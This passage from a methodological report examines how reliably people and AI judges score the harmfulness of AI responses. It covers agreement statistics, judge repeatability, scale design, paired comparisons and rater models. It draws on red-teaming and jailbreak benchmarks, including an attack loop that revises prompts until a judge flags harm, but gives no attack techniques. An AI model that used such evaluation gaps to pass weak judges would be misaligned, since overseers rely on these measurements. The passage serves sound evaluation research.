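| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.276 | 0.928 |

Agreement about the Claude models and GPT-5 was poor when measured by alpha and excellent when measured by AC2. Alpha, like kappa and the intraclass correlation, tends to be low when ratings have little spread, and about 87% of the ratings for GPT-5 were 1 or 2. AC2 counts close ratings as partial agreement and subtracts less for chance agreement when most ratings fall in one category.

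The relevant figure depends on the conclusion. The high AC2 supports the claim that raters generally saw GPT-5's responses as close to harmless. The low alpha means that one rater's score barely helps to decide which of two GPT-5 responses is worse. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, averaging the scores of 12 raters raises reliability from 0.28 to about 0.82. That is enough to separate about three levels of harm, so the panel means can roughly rank GPT-5's responses.

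*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, the earlier report on the first phase, gave a single alpha of 0.799 for all four models together, but the alphas for individual models ranged from 0.280 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.936 for GPT-4o. Like other pooled figures, the 0.799 also partly reflects differences between the models.

### Experts who disagree consistently

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They scored every response on eight factors. For a single expert's score, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. For the factor with the lowest agreement, the study contains good evidence that each expert scored consistently.

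Experts rated how clearly each response stated the AI's limits and recommended professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview, Rater C said that a high score required the response to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested getting help. Both rules are easy to reapply, so both experts might well have repeated most of their own scores if they had rated the responses again.

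The average ratings for this factor were 3.82 for Rater A, 3.54 for Rater B and 2.13 for Rater C. Occasion noise can't explain the 1.69-point gap between A and C, because random errors would have almost entirely cancelled over 360 responses. The variance between the three averages is 0.82. If lasting differences between the responses had a variance of 0.08 and the experts made no random errors, the intraclass correlation would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.82), or 0.09. The published figure of 0.087 could therefore occur even if each expert would always give the same response the same rating.

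The same figure could also result from larger differences between responses combined with larger random errors. The paper's explanation, that the experts held different clinical principles, is well supported for the constant gaps between experts but less so for disagreements about particular responses. The experts differed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD, with an average deviation of 0.60 points compared with 0.46. They may have had different attitudes to risk, or each may have found the suicidal cases harder to score consistently. If each expert had rescored 40 responses, the researchers could have estimated how much of the disagreement was random.

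Rater C could score very consistently on a retest of this factor and still barely distinguish between levels. Someone who gives a 2 to 92% of responses both times would match their earlier score about 85% of the time, even if they picked the other 8% of responses at random.

The study also shows why the direction of a scale is worth checking. According to the text, high scores on the two harm factors mean more potential harm, so Rater C saw the responses as the most harmful. But the rubric in the appendix defines 5 as no foreseeable harm and 1 as likely death or irreversible harm. If the experts followed the rubric, Rater C, who averaged 4.73 for severity, found the responses less harmful than the other two experts did.

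### Whether a higher score means more severe harm

Mishra and colleagues examine precision by testing whether each step up the scale corresponds to a greater chance that an item is unsafe. Crowd raters from different demographic groups used a scale from 0 to 4 to score pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. Five experts following detailed guidelines labelled each pair safe or unsafe, and the researchers used these labels as a stand-in for true severity. If three of the five experts called a pair unsafe, it counted as three unsafe items and two safe ones. The researchers took each group's most common score for a pair, choosing the more harmful score if there was a tie.

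Their first measure, monotonic precision area, is based on the share of expert labels that are "unsafe" at each score. If the group uses the scale well, this share rises as the score goes from 0 to 4. The measure adds up how far the share at each score exceeds the highest share at any lower score, counting every step below it. It then divides the total by its maximum. Three invented groups show how the measure behaves.

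| Group | Unsafe at 0 | Unsafe at 1 | Unsafe at 2 | Unsafe at 3 | Unsafe at 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 0.67 |
| Flat middle | 5% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 80% | 0.51 |
| Yes/no | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The second group is penalised because its scores of 1, 2 and 3 mean almost the same thing. But the third group gets a perfect result while making only one distinction. So a high value doesn't show that a group can separate five levels of harm, and the percentages at each score are more informative than the summary value.

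The second measure, weighted recall area, is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with no credit for ties. The researchers combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

When raters were grouped by ethnicity, age and gender together, the Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the first measure but were similar to other groups on the second. They could separate clearly safe images from clearly unsafe ones, but their higher scores less reliably indicated greater severity. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe labels didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Raters in general also tracked the experts less closely on biased images than on sexual or violent ones.

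This method can reveal redundant steps on a scale without anyone scoring an item twice, but a flat middle has several possible causes. The group's scores may be noisy, its members may treat 1, 2 and 3 as interchangeable, or they may be responding to harms that the experts' guidelines leave out. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that experts' labels are only one possible standard, and suggest using labels from the rest of the crowd instead. A retest would also help, because if members of the group reliably repeated their 1s, 2s and 3s, they would be making distinctions that the experts' labels don't capture.

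## Checking harm scores given by AI judges

Human-rated evaluations almost always lack a retest, but an evaluator can run one on an AI judge in minutes by having it score the same responses again. The evaluator learns less from this than from retesting human raters, because a model with the same input and settings largely repeats the same calculation, including its mistakes, while a person who returns after two weeks has to read and weigh each response again.

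### From probabilities to a score

The judge receives the response, usually with the prompt that led to it, and a rubric describing the possible scores. It then calculates a probability for each piece of text that could come next, including each score. Suppose it gives a probability of 50% to a score of 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8. The evaluator can turn these probabilities into a score in three ways:

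- Sample a score at random according to the probabilities. Two runs will then match 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).
- Set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The judge then gives the most probable score, 6, nearly every time.
- Average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 6.7. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, describe a method of this kind, G-Eval, which draws 20 scores from GPT-4 and weights them by probability.

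In this example the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.78 points, and setting the temperature to zero hides that spread without making the judgement more precise. If a trivial change in the prompt moved the probabilities to 39% for a 6 and 41% for a 7, the score at temperature zero would jump a whole point, while the weighted average would rise only from 6.7 to 6.8. The weighted average is steadier, but its decimals describe the model's probabilities and don't establish that a response at 6.8 is more harmful than one at 6.7.

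Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. The reasoning often almost determines the score, so a weighted average taken after a single piece of reasoning misses how much the reasoning varies from one run to the next. The score can even contradict the reasoning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that this happened frequently when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, and replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem.

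### How often judges repeat themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each, with random sampling and identical prompts and settings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Is a summary true to its article? (yes/no) | Which chatbot did better? (A, B or tie) |
|---|---|---|
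| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on the chatbots in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversations. The judges also scored summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly repeatable on coherence and factual consistency but very unrepeatable on fluency. (Alpha may be low there partly because most of the summaries were fluent.)

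The paper concludes that turning off sampling hurts agreement with people, but the evidence for this is weak. With sampling off, accuracy on the yes/no task was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in a typical single sampled run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs was 1.2 to 3.0 points more accurate than either.

Judges are usually more repeatable at temperature zero. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* is one of the larger tests.

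For this 2026 paper, researchers ran 12 models five times with each of three prompts, and the runs agreed at least 95.54% of the time. But Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much less stability when GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which word is most probable, and one changed word early on can lead to a different verdict.

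The overall score in Yorke's experiment moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. The stability check in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images, has the same limitation. The researchers scored identical outputs three times and found that average safety scores hardly changed, which supports comparisons between models. Individual scores could still have changed a good deal.

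Repeat runs on numerical scales are rarer, and these examples don't concern harm. For *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times at its default settings. The intraclass correlation for a single score was 0.748, which gives 2.6 distinguishable levels by the strata formula. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) describes GPT-5's scoring on a 100-point scale as robustly stable, with a variance of 21.8 across runs. If that is the variance of repeated scores for the same answer, the typical error is 4.7 points, and two single scores must differ by 13 points to pass the 95% test.

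### A repeatable judge can still be a poor one

A program that scored every response by its length would give the same scores each time, so in a retest it would appear to distinguish as many levels of harm as there are lengths, even though it measures only length.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small AI judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score the quality of 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people, and LLaMA scored responses 23 points too high on average.

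Suppose LLaMA's scores had a standard deviation of 20, and the few that changed between runs typically varied by 5 points. The strata formula would then give about 33 levels. To count only levels that people would recognise, we can use the squared correlation with the human average as the reliability. For Qwen, the better of the two, this reliability is 0.12, or less than one level. GPT-5's scores in *GroupToM-Bench* had a correlation of 0.76 with experts' scores, which gives a reliability of 0.58, or about two levels. That figure may be too low, because random error in the experts' scores also reduces the correlation.

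Larger judges can have stable biases too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare pairs of answers in both orders at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured one position. With Qwen, one position won about 69% of the time when it should have won half. The bias was much smaller for GPT-5.4 (about 58%) and almost absent for Claude Opus 4.6. Harm scores for single responses can't have this bias, but a retest would also fail to reveal that a judge always underrates politely worded dangers.

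### Changing the wording or the judge

Rewording an AI judge's instructions without changing their meaning is closer to asking a person again on a different day than rerunning the same instructions is. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Changing the judge prompt moved the share labelled harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points, and surface rewording alone moved it by up to 20.1. The labels were yes/no, so the size of the effect on a ten-point scale is unknown. Scoring more responses reduces the error from differences between reruns, but it doesn't reduce the shift from rewording.

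Rewording the response is another useful test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six judges on paraphrases and translations of the same responses. Their safety verdicts nearly always matched, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was substantially lower because some of the matches reflected how common one label was.

Replacing the judge also changes the results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that estimated rates of unsafe responses varied more with the scoring method than with the set of prompts. Scoring methods with strict thresholds and explicit rubrics were more stable.

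An audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), puts these sources of error on one scale. The essays received scores from 0 to 1,000, and the variance divides mainly into four parts:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their prompts | 14,552 |
| Some judges scoring higher than others throughout | 4,048 |
| Judges differing about particular essays | 3,471 |
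| Reruns of the same judge | 1,877 |

If one judge gives all the scores and only reruns count as error, reliability is 0.91 and the judge can separate about 4.5 levels. If the scores are meant to hold no matter which judge gives them, the middle two rows also count as error, and reliability falls to 0.61, which is enough to separate two levels. On another set of essays, the judges' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by 1% or less.

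### The same judge on different scales

Li and colleagues had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. The intraclass correlation across the three scales averaged 0.949 for toxic language and 0.958 for moral choices, but only 0.740 for open-ended chatbot answers. Mistral 7B's correlation on those answers was 0.479. Li and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the scales, but they ran the judges at a temperature of 1 and report no reruns on the same scale, so random sampling could account for much of it.

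The researchers also compared the judges' average score for each of 150 items with the average from 12 people.

| Scale | Agreement with all 12 people | With the six men | With the six women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

The paper recommends the 0-to-5 scale, but that scale's lead over the 0-to-10 scale comes mostly from the men, whose own scores were less reliable on the 0-to-10 scale. The lead is also small compared with the effect of other changes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale varied between 0.704 and 0.784 depending on the temperature. For open-ended chatbot answers, the 0-to-10 scale did best. Like the human results, these results don't provide much evidence about how many steps a scale needs.

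### Ten points, seven points and five

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score the severity of harmful requests from 0 to 10. The rubric has only four descriptions: no harm (0), minor and reversible harm (1 to 3), irreversible but non-fatal harm (4 to 6), and fatal or catastrophic harm (7 to 10). It gives no criteria for choosing between scores in the same range, such as 7 and 10.

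The benchmark contains 3,801 pairs of images and text, many of which disguise the same request in different ways. GPT-4o scored only certain undisguised versions, roughly 840 pairs judging by the published proportions, and those scores were copied to the other versions. This is reasonable if disguising a request doesn't change the harm it could cause. But any errors were copied too, so the average severity is about twice as uncertain as it would be if each pair had been scored independently. Because the scores were copied, their agreement across versions isn't evidence that GPT-4o would give the same request the same score again.

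GPT-4o also scored how harmful each model's responses were. Shi and colleagues report the average for harmful responses on a scale of 0 to 100, to two decimal places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 55.32 without written reasoning and 53.85 with it. The researchers treat this 1.47-point drop as an exception to the rule that reasoning makes responses more harmful. But each average covers about 500 responses, so if their scores had a standard deviation of 20, a difference of up to 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for any bias in the judge.

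The validation used 35 human annotators. GPT-4o matched their consensus on the severity level of requests 93.89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.901. GPT-4o and the annotators also agreed 92.22% of the time on how to order pairs of responses by harmfulness. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o matches human judgment on broad severity levels and on the order of clearly different responses. They don't test differences of a single point, since two randomly chosen responses will often be far apart.

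In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 rated financial and health advice from 1 to 7 for the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of safeguards. It combined these ratings into a safety score from 1 to 7, where 7 is safest. When the judge was given information showing that a user was highly vulnerable, the average score fell from about 5 to about 3.

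Part of that drop may come from the instructions, which allowed the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for those with strong resources. The rules also magnify small changes. If the likelihood of harm is 4, raising severity from 5 to 6 triggers a rule that sets the overall score at 2 or 3. The researchers acknowledge not validating the judge against experts. They take the similar results for three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence of reliability, but the same judge scored all of them, so a bias in the judge would produce the same pattern.

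MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reports of real incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT, the model's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other, though the article with the figures is forthcoming. Those figures will need to show agreement at each level. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the 13 harms, so a model could match experts on many "negligible" ratings and still confuse the upper levels.

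### When a finer scale does worse

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared four judge prompts, all with GPT-4o as the judge. For each harmful request, the test included four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. A prompt earned half the credit if all four harmful responses scored above every refusal, warning or safe alternative, and the other half if they also scored above the irrelevant and useless responses.

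| Judge prompt | Scale | Overall result | Ranking harm above refusals | Ranking harm above empty promises to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 0 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.632 |
| JailbreakBench | Safe/unsafe | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.506 |
| Fine-tuning Eval | 1 to 5 | 0.559 | 0.993 | 0.128 |
| PAIR | 1 to 10 | 0.507 | 0.949 | 0.086 |

The ten-point prompt came last because it gave high scores to responses such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide attached. The prompts also differ in their definitions of harm, so this doesn't prove that ten points are too many. A count of words shared with a known harmful answer scored 0.823, better than all four. Yang and colleagues tested only whether harmful responses rank above harmless ones, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a judge can tell a 6 from an 8.

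### Five levels checked against yes or no

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to score harm in simulated counselling conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). To validate the scores, they had two experts judge 100 conversations as harmful or not. Counting any score of 2 or more as harmful, they found that the model's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.327 for one, 0.387 for the other and 0.342 for their consensus.

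This check can't validate the differences between scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, because a judge that picked among them at random for every conversation it classified as harmful would get the same kappa. The paper nevertheless concludes that the rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions.

Even the judge's yes/no decisions about harm are doubtful. Kappa is low partly because the experts considered most of the conversations harmful, but the judge also often disagreed with them about the harmless ones. According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages, it marked as harmful 5 of the 9 conversations that one expert found harmless and 14 of the 23 that the other did. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rescored the counsellors' replies and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 41% to 62% of them, depending on which model played the counsellor. Lee and colleagues attribute this to differences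 in the counsellors' behaviour, but both judges read the same replies.

These errors matter more because the method revises an attack for up to five rounds and stops once the judge gives a score of 2 or higher. If a judge wrongly flags 20% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five harmless attempts 67% of the time. The reported success rates of 91% to nearly 100% could therefore be considerably too high.

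### What to ask for

A reader who wants to rely on small differences between an AI judge's scores should look for five things:

1. The exact model version, prompt, rubric and temperature, and whether each score is a single sample, the most probable number or an average.
2. Repeat scores for individual responses, both from plain reruns and from several reworded prompts. The standard error should include the differences between wordings.
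3. Results for responses like those in the real workload, separately for each kind of harm and each part of the scale.
4. A human test of neighbouring scores. People can look at pairs that the judge scored one point apart, without seeing the scores, and choose the more harmful response. If they pick the higher-scored one in only 55 of 100 pairs, the result is compatible with guessing.
5. Scores from people who rated the same responses twice.

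Repeated human ratings show how closely a judge could agree with a person. Random errors limit the correlation between their scores to about √(human reliability × judge reliability). If the person's scores have a reliability of 0.69, as in the health-state study, even a perfectly repeatable judge with the same standards would reach a correlation of about 0.83, so a judge that reached 0.80 would be close to the limit. If the person's reliability were 0.95, the limit would be 0.97, and a correlation of 0.80 would mean that the judge was missing distinctions the person makes consistently.

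## Getting finer measurements than one rating can give

A single score from an ordinary rater separates only about two levels of harm, but evaluators can separate more by combining many judgements. They can average scores from several people, ask people to compare responses, or use a statistical model to correct for how strict each rater is.

### How many raters ten levels need

Averaging *K* scores leaves the real variation between responses unchanged and divides the error variance by *K*. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the resulting reliability:

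reliability of the average = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one score. Rearranging it gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability *R*:

*K* = *R* / (1 − *R*) × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Separating ten levels takes a reliability of about 0.98. If one score has a reliability of 0.65, as in the student ratings that Li and colleagues collected, the number of raters required, *K*, is 49 × 0.54, or 26.4, so the evaluator needs 27. If one score has a reliability of 0.30, slightly better than the psychiatrists' pooled figure, the evaluator needs 115.

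| Target reliability | Levels, roughly | Raters needed if *r* = 0.65 | Raters needed if *r* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 11 | 45 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 27 | 115 |

The number of distinguishable levels grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so doubling the levels takes about four times as many raters. Three or four levels are often practical, but ten rarely are.

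The value of *r* has to come from responses like those in the real workload. If the pilot items are more varied, the formula will give too low a number of raters.

### Asking the same person again

Having one rater score everything several times may save money, but it removes only occasion noise. That rater's lasting differences from other people stay in the average.

Suppose raters' lasting views of a response differ with a standard deviation of 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and each rater's scores vary between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single score has a typical error of about 15.6 points (√(12² + 10²)) as an estimate of the raters' average view. Averaging four scores from one person, given on different days, reduces the error only to 13 points, and more repeats can't reduce it below 12. Averaging one score from each of four people reduces it to 7.8.

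For the same reason, putting a test–retest reliability into the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of repeats needed to measure one person's own view precisely, not the number of people a panel needs. Repeats are still worthwhile when that person's view matters, for example when only one available expert understands the chemistry.

### What averaging leaves behind

The formula also assumes that different raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose each rater has an individual error of 15 points, plus an error of 5 points that all raters share. The formula doesn't account for the shared error, so it predicts an error of 2.9 points for 27 raters and 1.4 for 115. The real errors are 5.8 and 5.2, so the extra 88 raters reduce the error by only 0.6 points.

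Some shared errors are avoidable. If every rater sees the responses in the same order, an answer that follows several appalling ones may look mild to all of them. Giving each rater a separate random order turns this shared error into individual errors, which average out across raters. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends the same remedy for AI judges that favour whichever answer comes first.

When people hold different views, the panel mean also depends on who is on the panel. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) cites research finding that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Suppose one group gives a response an average of 40 and another gives it 60. A panel with four times as many members from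 the first group as from the second will average 44, while an evenly divided panel will average 50. With 100 raters, the random error might be only 2 points, which is smaller than the 6-point difference between the panels.

The scores of 44 and 50 each estimate the average view of a particular population, so neither is the correct score. The evaluator has to decide which population the score should represent. If the score will be compared with a cut-off, the share of raters who put the response above it is often more informative than the mean.

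### Choosing the worse of two responses

Raters may find it easier to decide which of two responses is worse than to give either one a number. A rater's habit of scoring everything high also can't affect a comparison, because the rater doesn't assign scores.

The usual way to turn such choices into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a level and assumes that

log-odds of choosing A as worse than B = level of A − level of B

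Suppose 15 of 20 raters say that A is worse than B. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so A is 1.10 units above B. If 15 of 20 also say that B is worse than C, then A is 2.20 units above C. The model then predicts odds of 9 to 1 between A and C, with about 18 of 20 raters saying that A is worse. If only 12 said so, the model would fit badly, perhaps because raters were thinking about physical danger in one pair and humiliation in another. With real data, a program finds the levels that best fit all the choices at once.

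The units on this scale measure how often raters agree about an order. A gap of 1.10 means three-quarters of choices go one way, but doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of damage. If all 20 raters choose A over C, those choices alone can't show how far apart the two are, so the evaluator also needs responses that fall between them.

Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical. Thurstone's 19 crimes made 171 pairs, but 100 responses make 4,950. Evaluators can compare only a fraction of the pairs, as long as chains of comparisons link all the responses.

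### Whether comparisons are more reliable

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared paired choices with rubric scores by having practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work. For each of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions, each intended to be of a different quality. The lawyers made 1,530 paired choices and gave 1,539 scores using rubrics that award points for specific features. The choices matched the intended order much better than the scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150, and took less than half the time.

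Each individual judgement had a smaller advantage. A single choice matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for a comparison of rubric scores and 50% for guessing. Most of the remaining improvement came from combining judgements. Each pair had about 17 choices, and if each choice is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

The rubrics may also have rewarded features that the three versions shared, in which case their poor result is weak evidence about overall scores from 1 to 10. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested scores more directly by having five experts judge paintings both one at a time and in pairs. The experts agreed more when judging pairs in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion, and the gain was largest for overall impression, the vaguest criterion and the closest to a harm score.

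For AI judges, the gains from paired comparisons look modest. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five models' paired choices matched the order of people's emotional ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points better than direct scores from 1 to 7. When people had rated two items one point apart, the scale ordered them correctly 63% to 68% of the time. Comparisons therefore didn't make one-point differences easy to recover, perhaps because many of them were noise in the human ratings.

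### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more comparisons from each question. The rater sees four items and picks the most and least harmful. If the rater picks A as most harmful and D as least, we know the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as most harmful, minus the share in which they chose it as least harmful. If an item appears 48 times and raters choose it as most harmful 30 times and least harmful 3 times, it scores (30 − 3) / 48, or 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1.

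Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ratings for 3,207 positive and negative words and phrases. They collected the same number of answers for each method, split the answers into random halves and measured how closely the two halves agreed on the order of the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Three best-worst answers per term in each half were enough to reach 0.95, compared with ten ratings.

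That saving depends on how long the items take to read. With three answers per term and four terms per answer, people read each term 12 times, slightly more than the ten times needed for ten ratings. A single word takes almost no time to read, but four chatbot responses might run to a thousand words. For long responses, the two methods may take about the same effort to reach the same reliability.

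Best-worst scaling had a much larger advantage for phrases that were hard to rate. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation between halves was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Best-worst scaling might help similarly with borderline harmful responses, since they also tend to be complicated and close together.

*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to offensive language by having 725 crowdworkers judge 6,000 Reddit comments in sets of four. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgements. Scores from random halves of the judgements had a correlation of 0.88. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of 0.94 for the full data, which is enough to distinguish five or six levels of offensiveness.

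This figure may be somewhat too high, because both halves use the same sets. A comment grouped by chance with several vicious ones will look mild in both halves, so the calculation counts the effect of the grouping as a real difference between comments. The comparison by Kiritchenko and Mohammad has the same weakness, which affects only best-worst scaling. Unlike simple counting, a model such as Bradley–Terry can allow for how severe the other items in each set are.

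The published scores also show more decimals than the data support. With 48 judgements, scores can change only in steps of about 0.02, and a score of 0.521 is 25/48. A comment that raters choose as most offensive a quarter of the time and as least offensive another quarter scores 0, with a standard error of about 0.1 even if all 48 judgements are independent.

### Comparisons don't set a level

Comparisons alone can't show whether any of the responses is harmful. If all of them are dangerous, one still has to come last, and its score may be close to −1. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has a related problem. In that study, 17 pairs of students ranked three small models' responses to 984 prompts, giving 0 to any harmless response and ranking the others from 1 upwards. A 1 could therefore mean either the least harmful of several harmful responses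 or the only harmful one. The paper reports average ratings of 1.013, 1.014 and 0.804 for the three models, but these averages mix numbers with different meanings. The share of harmful responses (58%, 61% and 49%) is easier to interpret.

One solution is to include reference responses that a large panel has already scored. The evaluator can then report that a new response is worse than the reference at 60 and milder than the one at 70, and can use a reference response as the cut-off.

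Comparisons also face practical objections. *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (2020) proposes them for rating the severity of abuse, because even people struggle with the unclear boundaries between categories. But Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, warn that the method may be impractical in companies' existing annotation systems. A company that has to score each response as it arrives can't wait for three others to compare it with.

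### When the method reverses the order

A deeper objection is that comparing two acts can change which one people consider worse. For *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), Landy, Lemli and colleagues wrote six pairs of stories. Each pair has one story in which someone kills one person indirectly to save 5 others, and one in which someone kills one person directly and violently to save 100.

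In the first study, some of the 305 participants rated only the direct killings, some rated only the indirect ones, and the rest rated both on the same page. Higher numbers meant the act was more right.

| How participants saw the stories | Direct killing to save 100 | Indirect killing to save 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Direct killing seemed clearly worse when participants saw only one kind of story, but not when they saw both. Because the two side-by-side averages are so close, this study is better evidence that the gap disappeared than that it reversed. However, the published article, *Moral preference reversals* (2024), reports a reversal in three studies, including one in which the same people judged the stories both separately and side by side.

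In other studies, participants filled in a missing number of lives that would make the two acts equally right. Their answers implied that the direct killing was the better act in 92% of pairs, but when participants chose between the acts, they preferred it in 60%. In the last study, 134 students attended two sessions about two weeks apart. They filled in numbers in one session and either chose between the acts or rated them in the other. They favoured the direct killing in 54% of pairs when choosing, 52% when rating and 86% when filling in numbers.

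So choosing and rating gave nearly the same result when participants could see both acts. For harm scores, it matters whether raters see responses alone or together. A rater who sees only a brutally worded response may react to its tone. With a polite response beside it, the same rater may notice that the polite one could injure far more people. Showing responses together probably helps when raters would otherwise overlook the scale of the harm, but showing them alone is better for predicting how a user who sees only one response will react.

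The effect also appears outside stories about killing. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people to weigh a more effective treatment against one that gave patients a better quality of life. Participants gave effectiveness more priority when they saw both treatments at once than when they saw them one after the other. An evaluator who switches from ratings to comparisons may therefore get more consistent results but measure something slightly different.

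### Separating the response from the rater

Averaging is inefficient when much of the disagreement comes from some raters being stricter than others. A Rasch model can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust the scores for it.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used such a model on 50,070 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising. For any two neighbouring answers to a question, the model assumes that

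log-odds of the more hateful answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's reluctance − difficulty of that step

Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring answers. A rater whose reluctance is one unit above average will give the more hateful answer 27% of the time, and a rater one unit below average will give it 73% of the time. Once the model has estimated their reluctance, it can count that answer from the more reluctant rater as stronger evidence that the comment is hateful.

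The model can make this correction only if raters' workloads overlap. If one rater scores only the first hundred comments and another only the second hundred, nobody can tell whether the second rater was stricter or had worse comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each of their 11,143 raters 20 comments, plus 6 from a reference set that many others also scored. Four raters saw each comment outside the reference set, in overlapping groups that linked all the raters.

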